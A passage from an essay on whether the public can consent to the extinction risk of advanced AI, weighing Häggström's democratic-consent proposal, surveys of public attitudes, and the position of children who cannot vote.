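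But anything weaker than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", a phrase Häggström quotes from Hansson's 2006 article "Informed consent out of context". He also cites Wong's 2016 discussion of consent to geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate. He thinks geoengineering may be the closest comparison to AI in the literature, since both could affect virtually everyone on Earth. Nobody could opt out of a changed climate or human extinction in the way a patient can refuse an operation.

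Häggström's alternative, democratic consent, is different from every individual consenting. Hansson rejects the idea that if most people accept a risk, we may impose it on those who don't. An election is better understood as a fair way to decide when people disagree and have to share the result. People who lose a vote about taxes, for example, have some consolation because they have had their say and can usually try to reverse the decision at the next election. They wouldn't have that consolation if the decision led to extinction.

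It also matters who votes. The leading companies Häggström discusses are mostly American, but an American election would leave out about 96% of humanity. He wants strict regulation to begin in the United States, followed soon by binding international agreements. These would give more people a say, but often only through governments they did not choose.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys can show whether people seem willing to give permission, though a survey result isn't itself permission. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the institute described as fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. The institute's longer analysis of the same survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that nearly three quarters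 favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, but a majority expected someone to build superhuman AI.

The 64% combines two opinions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The institute also organised the call for a ban that accompanied the poll, and Transformer discloses that the institute is a donor to its publisher. "Unregulated" is an unattractive word to put in a question, and "proven safe" could mean a 1% risk to one person and one in a billion to another.

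A survey of 933 Australians came closer to a number. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of them expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares experts' estimates of the current risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

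If we treat the launch in the running example as a single flight, its 10% risk is 3 million times the aviation figure. Even Aaronson's 2% is 600,000 times as high. A risk of one in 30 million would still mean about 270 expected deaths among 8 billion people. The comparison is loose, because participants were saying what they expect of AI systems in general, not choosing an acceptable chance of extinction, and probably few of them knew the aviation figure.

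Some people who expect a disaster don't treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Although 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" is a little unfair, since people may care about extinction but think nobody can prevent it, or worry more about next month's rent. The result therefore doesn't show that they accept the risk.

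Häggström also wants voters to be well informed. The Existential Risk Observatory has studied a small part of this since December 2022 by asking people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts them as aware of the danger from AI only if they mention AI, robots or something similar. The question doesn't suggest the answer, but a person can name AI and still know very little about how large the risk is or whether waiting would reduce it.

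### What adults can't settle for children

Suppose all of Häggström's conditions were met, and 80% of adults voted to accept the 10% risk. Even if the vote were unanimous, the four-year-old would not have consented, and adults can give up only their own complaints.

Parents may accept some risks for their children. A mother may agree to a dangerous operation if her daughter needs it, but she may not enrol a healthy daughter in an experiment with a 10% chance of killing her so that other people can have better medicines. If an early launch is worse for a child than waiting, her parents' votes for it look more like agreeing to the experiment than to the operation. Many adults would also be voting partly for themselves, and the old and the ill have the most to gain from an early launch.

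Hansson says that a majority's willingness doesn't entitle us to impose a risk on someone who refuses it. The four-year-old hasn't refused, but it would be strange if being too young to refuse gave her less protection than an adult has. Voters therefore owe her a justification. A father who votes to go ahead should consider how he could justify his vote if the launch kills his daughter, and one who votes to wait should consider how he could justify his to the parents of the boy with leukaemia.
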